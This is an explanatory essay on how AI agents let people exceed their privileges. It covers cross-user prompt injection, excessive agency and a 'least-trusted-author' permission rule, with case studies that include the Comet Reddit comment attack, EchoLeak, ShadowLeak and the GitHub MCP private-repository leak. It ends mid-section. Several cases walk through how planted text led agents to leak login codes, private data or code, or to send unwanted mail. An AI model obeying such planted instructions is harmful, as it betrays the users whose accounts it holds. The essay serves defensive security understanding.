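# How AI agents let people exceed their privileges: cross-user prompt injection and excessive agency

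## Privileges, agents and the two kinds of escalation

Privilege escalation is a security breach in which a person gains access to data or functions that a system's owner did not mean them to have. AI agents give it a new form. An agent is a language model that can call software functions to read data or take actions, and it often reads text written by one person while it holds the authority of another. If that text steers the agent, the person who wrote it can do things the system would not let them do directly. The text might be a product review, an email, a bug report, or a customer's message in a support chat.

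### How a web application decides who may do what

When a customer logs in to an ordinary web shop with a password, the server checks it against its records. The server then opens a session, a record that this browser belongs to this customer, and sends the browser a session token, a long random string that outsiders cannot guess. The browser attaches the token to every later request. When a request arrives, for example to show an invoice, the server uses the token to identify the customer and runs a permission check to decide whether this customer may perform this function on this object.

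Programmers can forget either half of that check. Suppose every customer may open invoices, and the invoice number appears in the web address. A customer changes the number by one. The server checks only that the customer has logged in, so it sends back another customer's invoice. This is horizontal escalation, which means gaining access to the data or functions of another user with the same level of privilege.

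Now suppose that the shop hides its price-setting page from customers' menus, but the server doesn't check the rank of whoever sends a request to that page. A customer who guesses the address can change the prices. This is vertical escalation, which means gaining functions that the system reserves for a higher rank, such as an administrator's. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of escalation in operating systems. On a shared Linux or Unix machine, a low-ranking user exploits a bug to reach another user's resources (horizontal) or to gain the powers of root, the account that may do everything (vertical).

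A check that covers only functions will miss the invoice thief, who used a permitted function on the wrong object. It will catch the price-changer, who used a function that no customer should have had.

### Tool calls, and why instructions and data run together

A language model only produces text, so it can't buy or delete anything by itself. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an essay by David Brauchler, who leads the AI security practice at the consultancy NCC Group, describes how developers let a model take such actions. The model outputs a tool call, a small piece of structured text that names a function and gives the values to run it with. Ordinary code around the model reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at one moment. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the loop repeats until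 the task is done.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking assistant as its example. The user asks the agent to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and orders whatever is missing. Formally, the agent draws each action from the model's output given the user's prompt, the record of all earlier actions and their results, and a memory that lasts between sessions. The formula lists these inputs separately, but they all go into the same model, so a sentence from a recipe blog can influence the next action much as the user's request can.

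A model sometimes ignores orders that turn up in a recipe, and developers train models to do so more often. But NCC Group argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees it. The models grew out of systems trained to continue text plausibly, and their ability to follow instructions is a useful by-product of that training. On this view, an instruction is closer to a suggestion. The model has no built-in way to mark one part of its context as commands and another as data.

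In prompt injection, somebody exploits this by writing text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of the person it serves. Brauchler calls the attack cross-user prompt injection when one person plants the text and another person's session triggers it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, calls the same attack indirect prompt injection. Brauchler prefers his term because of a parallel with web browsers. Browsers run code constantly, and this becomes dangerous only when an attacker gets code to run in somebody else's browsing session, which is called cross-site scripting. Similarly, a user who types odd instructions into a private chat harms nobody else, as long as the agent has no more power than that user.

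### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered this kind of problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into code a machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.

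The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file inside the system directory. MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* explain that it therefore held a special licence to write there, which ordinary users lacked. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* describes a version of the attack in which the protected file holds billing records. The user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file, finds that it may, and lets the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

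Every check here worked as designed, because the compiler, not the user, opened the billing file, and the compiler had permission. The failure occurred because the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the system's owner who licensed it, and the request to open the file didn't record which authority applied. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, a term that is still used. A confused deputy has authority of its own, and somebody induces it to use that authority for a person who lacks it.

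An agent closely fits the description of a confused deputy, and it is easier to manipulate than the compiler was. The Tymshare user could choose only a file name, but someone who gets text into an agent's context can influence which function runs, on what object, with what values and how many times.

### The least-trusted-author rule

Brauchler starts from the premise that anyone who supplies a substantial part of a model's input can steer its output, sometimes completely, and that developers can't predict which inputs will do so. NCC Group therefore recommends treating any model that reads an attacker's text as that attacker's agent. Developers should trust a model that reads from several sources only as much as they trust the author of the least trusted source, and give it only the functions that author could already use.

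The essay says, for example, that an agent that reads a public forum should have no access to the current user's account settings, since other forum members have none. It also says that an agent that takes input from a standard user should have no administrator functions. Brauchler calls the corresponding failures the two most common escalations that agents introduce: cross-user prompt injection, which is horizontal, and excessive agency, which is vertical. Excessive agency means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task, user or input justifies. The claim that these are the most common is based on the firm's experience of attacking its clients' systems, and the essay gives no counts.

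Brauchler put the rule more bluntly in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, saying that we can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". His example is an assistant that can fetch the weather, buy products and delete the user's account. The user asks about the weather, and the weather service's reply contains a forecast followed by an order to buy a book a hundred times. A weather service has no right to spend the user's money, so once its reply enters the context, the assistant should not be able to spend it either.

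The rule gets more precise when written with sets. The notation is this text's own; Brauchler states the idea in words, though one of his slides does carry the label "trust intersection". For each person *a*, let P(*a*) be the set of pairs (function, object) such that *a* may run that function on that object. Let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be the authors of a context C, counting everyone who wrote any part of it. Then the agent may make only the calls in

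Allowed(C) = P(*a*₁) ∩ P(*a*₂) ∩ … ∩ P(*a*ₙ)

These are the pairs that every one of the authors could have carried out without the agent's help.

In a small example shop, a member of the public has an account and writes reviews. A shopper has another account with the same privileges, and an administrator runs the shop.

| Person | What the shop permits, as (function, object) |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewer | (read, product page), (post, product page), (buy, reviewer's account), (close, reviewer's account) |
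| Shopper | (read, product page), (post, product page), (buy, shopper's account), (close, shopper's account) |
| Administrator | (read, product page), (post, product page), (reprice, product page), (close, reviewer's account), (close, shopper's account) |

The developer who wrote the assistant's standing instructions is also an author. The shop trusts the developer with every pair in the table, so including the developer's set does not change the intersection.

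When the shopper is alone in a chat with the shop's assistant, Allowed(C) is the shopper's row, and the agent may buy things from the shopper's account. Suppose the shopper asks the agent to cut the price of a kettle. The rule forbids the call because (reprice, product page) is missing from the shopper's row. But many applications run their tool calls with a service credential, a key that belongs to the application rather than to a person and often has wider rights than any single user. With such a key, the call would succeed, and a customer would have done an administrator's job. This is vertical escalation through excessive agency, and it doesn't require a third party to plant instructions.

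Next, the shopper asks what other customers think of the kettle. The agent fetches the product page, and the reviewer's text enters the context. The intersection shrinks to (read, product page) and (post, product page). The agent can still summarise the reviews, but it can no longer buy. If the review contains a hidden instruction to buy ten kettles, the agent cannot carry it out.

This case also shows why the sets must hold pairs of functions and objects. If they held only functions, both the reviewer's set and the shopper's would contain read, post, buy and close, so their intersection would include "buy". An agent working in the shopper's session would then be allowed to buy from the shopper's account on the reviewer's instructions. But the reviewer may buy only from the reviewer's own account, and (buy, reviewer's account) is a different pair from (buy, shopper's account). A rule about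 functions alone would still have stopped the price cut, since neither customer may reprice anything, but it would allow the horizontal attack.

Siu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their source permission graph, which links people and other sources to resources. For example, user A is linked to A's calendar but not to B's. The shop's pairs also include what each person may do with the resource.

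In the last case, the administrator's agent reads the same review. The intersection now contains reading, posting and one more pair, (close, reviewer's account). Beyond causing a stray post, the review can at most get the reviewer's own account closed, which the reviewer could have done without an agent. It cannot change prices or close the shopper's account.

When a model rewrites someone's text, that person still counts as an author of the result. If one model summarises the reviews and a second model reads the summary, the second has still read the reviewers' words in another form. NCC Group describes trust as flowing downstream in this way and warns that a malicious review can poison a whole conversation by getting a new injection into the summary. In the notation, a model's output has every author in the model's context as an author.

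The other refinement concerns leaks. Suppose the shopper mentioned a home address earlier in the chat, and the agent then read the hostile review. Both customers may post on the product page, so (post, product page) remains in the intersection, and the agent could publish the address there. The rule as written restricts the agent's actions but not the information it passes along when it acts. Siu and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, data isolation, under which information may flow only where the permissions allow. A designer who relies on the pairs alone must ensure that no context combines private text, hostile text and a function that publishes.

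The rule also blocks legitimate work. An administrator might reasonably want an agent to read the day's reviews and close the spammers' accounts. Once the agent has read reviews from two people, the intersection of privileges no longer lets it close either account, because neither reviewer may close the other's. To allow this task, designers must keep the reviews away from the model that can close accounts, or have a person confirm each closure.

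### OWASP's categories

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* casts the net wider than Brauchler does. It covers any damaging action that follows from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. An agent that deletes files because of a hallucination counts, with no attacker anywhere. The entry traces the weakness to three roots:

- **Functionality.** The agent has functions that its job does not need. A developer wants it to read documents from a repository, but the off-the-shelf extension can also modify and delete them.
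- **Permissions.** The functions have more access to other systems than they need. A tool that should only read a database logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records.
- **Autonomy.** The application carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without any independent confirmation.

The foundation's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The extension it uses to read mail can also send it, and a malicious email gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent the attack by removing any one of the root causes, either by choosing an extension that only reads mail, by logging in with read-only access, or by making the user review each draft and press "send".

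Horizontal and vertical escalation are defined by what the attacker gains rather than how the attack works, so either can result from cross-user prompt injection or excessive agency. OWASP's examples of excessive permissions include a tool that reads the current user's documents through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. If a user persuades an agent with this tool to open a colleague's file, excessive agency has caused horizontal escalation. A planted review that reaches an administrator's session is cross-user prompt injection, but its author could gain the administrator's privileges, which is vertical escalation. Brauchler's pairing of injection with horizontal escalation and excessive agency with vertical therefore describes what testers usually find.

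Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and gave the same three root causes. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not make the top ten if ranked by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it.

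The case for excessive agency depends less on such reasoning. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the list's new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. In the same announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that security must proceed by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what the systems can reach.

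OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper once models began to plan and act by themselves. The entry closest to privilege escalation is ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from January, describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. Credentials sit in the agent's context, memory or tool results, and are passed on when one agent hands a task to another.

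His example is a programming assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handoff, the token leaks to a lower-ranking agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public or to delete it. Sotiropoulos calls the agent a confused deputy. The label fits, although Tymshare gave its compiler the licence on purpose, whereas nobody decided that the coordinating agent should have the token.

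### Competing definitions of escalation

Ji and colleagues measure escalation against what the task needs, rather than against what people may do, the measure used so far. For a user's query *q*, they posit a minimal set T*q* of actions required to fulfil it, counting both tool calls and messages between agents, along with all their values. Any action outside T*q* is privilege escalation. The definition comes from the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. It is attractive because it covers direct and indirect injection, poisoned document stores, untrusted agents and confused deputies.

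Each standard counts some cases as escalation that the other does not. Suppose the shopper asks for the kettle's dimensions, and a badly worded product description from the shop's own developer misleads the agent into also buying the kettle from the shopper's account. This is escalation by Ji and colleagues' definition, since the query did not require a purchase. Under the least-trusted-author rule, it is only a mistake within the shopper's own rights, because nobody has gained a privilege they lacked.

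If the shopper instead asks outright for a lower price, the query requires repricing, so under a literal reading of the definition there is no escalation, even though a customer has used an administrator's function. Ji and colleagues clearly do not intend that result, since they list malicious users among their attackers, and the adversary in their smart-home demonstration is a guest who tries to get the front door opened. But the formula itself does not take the user's privilege level into account.

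It also asks for something that is hard to come by. Ji and colleagues concede that the minimal set comes from an oracle, an imagined source of perfect answers, and that defenders often do not know it in advance. Which actions does "buy me the best-reviewed kettle" require? The answer depends on reviews that the agent has yet to read, and a dishonest reviewer can shape it. The author rule needs only two records, who wrote each piece of text and who may do what, and a shop can keep both before any agent runs. (Keeping the authorship record accurate in a long conversation is hard enough.)

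Siu and colleagues offer another standard, under which the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. A request to delete a file may be routine cleanup when it comes from the user and sabotage when it comes from a web page. This is probably the most accurate of the three standards for describing what went wrong in an attack. But to apply it, a defender has to know which text in the context produced the action. Siu and colleagues say that this information is not explicitly available and must be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

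The least-trusted-author rule avoids the problem by treating any text that was present as a possible cause. Ordinary code can therefore enforce it, but it also blocks many legitimate actions. A shopper who wants the best-reviewed kettle gets a recommendation but has to press the "buy" button personally.

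## A web comment or email that uses the reader's account

An agent built into a web browser can act on every site where its user has logged in, whereas the example shop's assistant could act in only one place. A stranger's text on one site can therefore get the agent to use the user's account on another.

In July 2025 a researcher at the browser maker Brave found a working example in Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's browser. Comet's assistant can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a comment on the discussion site Reddit could make the assistant give away the reader's Perplexity account.

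### The Comet demonstration

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop code from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading another origin's pages. If someone has Reddit open in one tab and Gmail in another, code on the Reddit page can't read the mail, even though the browser is logged in to both. The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can read something in Gmail and type it into Reddit.

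Comet's assistant could do what its user could do. In Brave's demonstration, an attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions for the assistant hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user opens the page, clicks the button that asks Comet for a summary, and does nothing more.

| What the agent did | Whose text prompted it | Whose authority it used | Why the same-origin policy did not help |
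| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the Reddit page | The user's request for a summary | The user's view of a public page | The assistant is part of the browser and may read the page on screen |
| Opened the user's Perplexity account page and took the email address from it | The commenter's | The user's Perplexity login | The browser went to the page directly, as if the user had typed its address |
| Asked Perplexity to email a login code to that address | The commenter's | Nobody's, since a login form is open to any visitor | The agent filled in a form on Perplexity's own site |
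| Opened Gmail and read the code | The commenter's | The user's Gmail login | The browser again went to the page directly |
| Posted the email address and the code as a reply to the comment | The commenter's | The user's Reddit login | The agent posted to Reddit from Reddit's own page |

The login code passed from Gmail to Reddit through the model's context, which the same-origin policy doesn't control. No script from one site read a page from another. The separation between origins even helped the attacker. The user was already logged in to Perplexity, so the site had no reason to send a code. The instructions therefore directed the agent to a variant spelling of Perplexity's address, which a browser treats as a separate origin. The existing login didn't apply there, so the agent could start a new one.

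Perplexity emails the code to check that whoever is logging in can read the account holder's mail. The agent could read it, so the check told Perplexity nothing about the person who would use the code. With the address and the code, the commenter could take over the account. (The reply was public, so in principle anybody else reading the thread could have got there first.)

This is horizontal escalation, because the commenter and the user are both ordinary customers of all three services. The commenter could have requested a code or posted a reply without help, but needed the user's authority to read the user's account page and inbox. The least-trusted-author rule would have blocked both reads.

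Chaikin and Sahib trace the fault to Comet passing part of the web page to the model without marking which text came from the user and which from the page. They recommend that browsers separate the two, but consider the model's output potentially unsafe even then, because the model has still read the untrusted text. They also ask why a browser needs the power to open someone's email when the task is to summarise a Reddit discussion. This objection concerns excessive agency and would apply even if Comet had labelled the text perfectly.

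Brave reported the vulnerability to Perplexity on 25 July, and Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. The vulnerability appeared fixed in a test on 13 August, so Brave published its findings in a post on 20 August. It later added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

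Brave was developing a rival browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in finding security flaws in Comet. But Perplexity accepted the original report, and Brave soon found similar problems in other companies' products.

### Other browsers, and other places to put the text

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported a second way to inject instructions into Comet in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue text that people can hardly see on a yellow background. Comet extracted the words from the image and gave them to the model along with the user's question. Brave thinks text-recognition software did this but can't be sure, because Comet's source code isn't public. A filter that inspects only the text of a web page would miss instructions in an image.

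Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted the visible text of a page. When the user told the assistant to go to a website, even without asking for a summary, Fellou sent the site's content to the model, and text on the page could override the user's request. Brave reported this to Fellou's makers on 20 August, two months before publishing it. Brave's timeline for the two October findings mentions no fix for either. Brave later published another injection, in the browser Opera Neon, which it had held back at Opera's request.

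OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in the same month. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a recap on his personal website, that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. The browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. A hostile comment can still mislead the agent, but the agent can't access the user's accounts. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, OpenAI recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". Willison worried that OpenAI's protections would create a false sense of security, because somebody will get through if an attack is harder but still possible.

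The advice about trusted sites is also weak because a user may have good reason to trust Reddit or a large shop, but no reason to trust the strangers who post there. The attacker in Brave's example didn't control the website and only had to post a comment.

### From comments to email

Instructions planted in a web comment affect whoever asks an agent to summarize the page, whereas an attacker who sends them by email can choose the victim. The email also arrives in the inbox, where many agents look for tasks.

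OpenAI demonstrated such an attack on its own product, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but while scanning the inbox the agent followed hidden instructions in an email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI had found a new class of prompt injection attacks through automated red teaming, in which software searches for ways to break the agent. It responded by training a new model against them and strengthening the safeguards around it. OpenAI also said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

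Taking away the agent's ability to send mail would have prevented the resignation, but it doesn't prevent leaks, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a write function

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and documents that the employee is allowed to see. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could use Copilot to extract some of that material, and named the flaw EchoLeak. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into parts that are fairly harmless on their own.

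The outsider emails someone in the organisation. Copilot retrieves the email as possible source material for an answer, which puts its text into the model's context. The model follows the instructions in the email, gathers other data from the organisation's files, and puts that data into a web request that the outsider can observe. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

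The last step relies on how web addresses work. When a program loads a picture from the internet, it sends the picture's full address to the server, and an address can have extra text on the end. Suppose an assistant's answer includes a picture whose address ends in the code name of a secret project. When the chat window tries to load the picture, it sends the code name to the server, though to the user it appears only to be fetching something. The server's owner can then read the code name in the server's log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

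An agent can therefore leak data without a function for sending, posting or saving. It needs access to private data, a stranger's text in its context, and an outbound channel, which may be as minor as the ability to display a picture. A developer who reviews only the agent's list of functions could overlook this channel, because the surrounding software displays the answer. A rule that covers only actions wouldn't prevent the leak either, since anyone is allowed to load a public picture. Siu and colleagues' data isolation would close this gap.

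Neither horizontal nor vertical escalation fits this case well, because the attacker had no account in the organisation. Vertical escalation is probably closer, since the attacker obtained something reserved for insiders.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker could exploit it over the network without any privileges or any action by the victim. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw centrally.

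The subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since Aim Security carried out the attack as research and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same assistant that was not zero-click, because the data left only if the user clicked a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into the link, as characters that the user couldn't see. The flaw came to light in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, which removes the channel even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

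Some agents can't easily do without web access. ChatGPT's Deep Research, for example, has to open web pages to gather material for its reports. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on it known as ShadowLeak. They connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and then open a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and machines might not have seen it. The researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

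### Agents that browse, email and buy in late 2026

By late 2026, consumer agents combined the powers that these attacks exploited. OpenAI launched one such product, dots, on 29 September 2026. *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents, and they keep working when the user isn't in a chat. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects.

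Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer tried a dot at the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's report, the dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding a lease and researching city websites. Several of these useful tasks require the agent to read what other people have written and then act for its owner, and the radio producer's message reaches a model in much the same way as the Reddit comment.

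On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive Pro plan to ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

Dots can now also sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the procedure, quoting OpenAI's help pages. If the password is stored in the password manager 1Password, the user checks the site's address there and approves the login, and the model never receives the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve later visits during that session.

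This stops a hostile page from tricking the model into revealing the password, but it doesn't protect a session that is already open. The attacker in the Comet case never learned the user's Gmail password and didn't need it, because the browser was already logged in.

According to OpenAI, a user also has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. In the recommended setting, a dot also asks before opening each new website. An activity page lists the steps it has taken. OpenAI says its defences against planted instructions reduce the risk of an unwanted action "but they do not eliminate it".

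Of these limits, the rule about new websites looks the most useful against a leak like ShadowLeak, from 2025, because the dot would have to ask before visiting the attacker's address, and a careful user might wonder why. The rule would do less against a copy of the Comet attack of the same year, in which the agent visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, because a user could easily have approved all three already. The limits on payments and password changes wouldn't apply to reading a login code in an inbox. The separate check that OpenAI runs before a dot acts might catch the public reply, but it has to judge whether the action fits what the user wanted.

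Memory could make a successful injection last longer. Xcelcor reports that users can't currently view or delete individual memories a dot has stored. If a planted instruction got into those memories, the user would have trouble finding it.

Purchases have firmer limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system in which the agent never receives the card details and every purchase requires a security check. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. A malicious product review can't complete that check, but it might still influence which product the agent presents, and the user might approve it.

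The Wallet launched in November for Pro subscribers in the United States, and American Plus users got it on 2 December, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI expects to let users delegate more to their agents over time, so it may stop requiring a scan for every purchase.

Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free to use, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a reason to make buying through the agent easy, and every extra confirmation slows it down. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Facebook's former security chief Joe Sullivan warns that the access that makes agents like Muse useful can also endanger their users.

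The severity of a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, depended on a confirmation setting. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other extension in the same browser to start one of the agent's nine built-in tasks. The agent waited for a click before starting but didn't check that a person had made it, so another extension could forge one. The agent would then read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. The attack needed no planted text, so it is a confused deputy of the older kind. Manifold rated the flaw high-severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the agent would then read their data silently.

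### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers carried out the attacks on Comet, Copilot, Deep Research and Claude for Chrome and reported them to the companies or the public. Criminals have no reason to report their attacks, so evidence about them has to come from other sources, mainly web scans and observation of criminal forums.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and finally checked the results by hand. They needed all three stages because most passages containing those phrases are harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

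Most of the real instructions they found were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A small number aimed to steal data, and some told the agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google judged these to be crude and saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post doesn't give the underlying counts, so it's hard to tell how meaningful the increase is. The scan also largely missed the two routes that Brave and Aim Security had used, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and contains no private email.

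*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger academic survey, found a similar mixture. It analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in its code, which suggests that they were meant for machines.

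The survey also tested whether such instructions work. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, smaller models reading a page as plain text complied most often, in up to 8 per cent of tests. Models complied less often when they received the page with its structure intact. The tests used instructions that people had left on the web, many of them copied from a template, so the figures probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve by tailoring the text to one product, as Brave did with Comet.

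Some planted instructions do have criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports on ten that the security company Forcepoint found on the web, whose goals included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said that the harm depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser AI which can only summarise is low-risk. That is true of an agent that sees only the page, but it would not fit Comet, whose users had asked only for a summary, or an assistant like Copilot that answers from private files.

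Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools and services. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw them advertised on closed forums in July 2026, some by subscription. Proofpoint interprets the trade as preparation for attacks on AI assistants and agents.

This evidence shows that people plant hostile instructions and that some of them want money, but it provides much less information about victims. A scan can find an instruction on a page but can't show whether an agent ever obeyed it, and a forum advertisement doesn't prove that the tool works or that anybody has used it. Finding victims would require the agents' records of what they read before acting. In a case like ShadowLeak, the company that runs the agent holds those records, and the person whose data was taken may have no sign that anything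 happened.

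## A public bug report that reaches private code and release keys

Software developers connect agents to accounts that hold valuable material, and much of what developers read at work comes from strangers. On GitHub, a project's files and their history make up a repository, which its owner can keep private or make public. Anyone with an account can file an issue on a public repository to report a bug or request a feature. They can also open a pull request, which is a publicly visible proposal to change the code.

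In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how one issue on a public repository could make a developer's agent publish material from private repositories.

### One token for every repository

The agent reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools such as databases, websites and files. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and GitHub provides an open-source one separate from its main platform. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server gives an agent access to private information because it works on the user's own account. The user supplies an access token, which GitHub accepts in place of a password.

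Invariant Labs set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that held a simple Pacman game. It then filed an issue on the Pacman repository that asked for more information about the game's author and directed the agent to the author's other repositories. The account's owner only asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. Claude read them, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a new pull request on the Pacman project. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

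GitHub had no reason to refuse any of these calls. Each carried a valid token, and the developer was allowed to list the issues on the Pacman repository, read the private repositories and open a pull request on Pacman. Nothing in the calls showed that a stranger's text had prompted them. Invariant Labs therefore says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem with a patch on its side alone.

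The least-trusted-author rule would have stopped the agent from reading the private repositories, because the stranger who wrote the issue had no permission to read them. It would still have let the agent open the pull request, because any stranger can open one. So, as with the shopper's home address, if private code was already in the conversation when the agent read the issue, the rule would not have stopped the agent from leaking it through a pull request.

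Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a stricter policy that would also cover this case. Ordinary code compares the repositories named in the agent's calls and raises a violation if they differ. But the policy also prevents a developer from asking the agent to copy a fix from one project to another in a single session.

A narrower token is a simpler way to limit the damage. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* noted that GitHub lets users create tokens that cover a single repository. With a token for only the Pacman game, the agent would still have read the malicious issue and might still have followed its instructions, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories. The attacker could have caused trouble only inside the Pacman project, for example with an unwanted pull request or, if the token allowed it,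 a change to the code.

Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often rigid and limit what an agent can do. A developer with thirty repositories would have to keep switching tokens, and many would rather create one that covers everything. This explains why broad tokens are common, but it doesn't make a narrow one any less effective.

Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. A careful user might have wondered why the agent needed a private repository to look at the Pacman issues. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking the agent's actions, but that the researchers suspect many choose "Always Allow".

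Willison's weblog entry, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send information out. The same combination made the Copilot leak possible, and GitHub's server offers all three as ordinary features of one tool.

GitHub (2025) announced in August 2025 that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. The scan is meant to catch an agent pasting a key into a public page. It probably wouldn't have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the leaked salary and plan to move abroad don't look like credentials.

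### Text that only the agent could see

Any developer who opened the Pacman issue could have read the instructions in it. In July 2026, Manifold Security, which also found the flaw in Claude for Chrome, published an attack whose text a human reviewer would not see.

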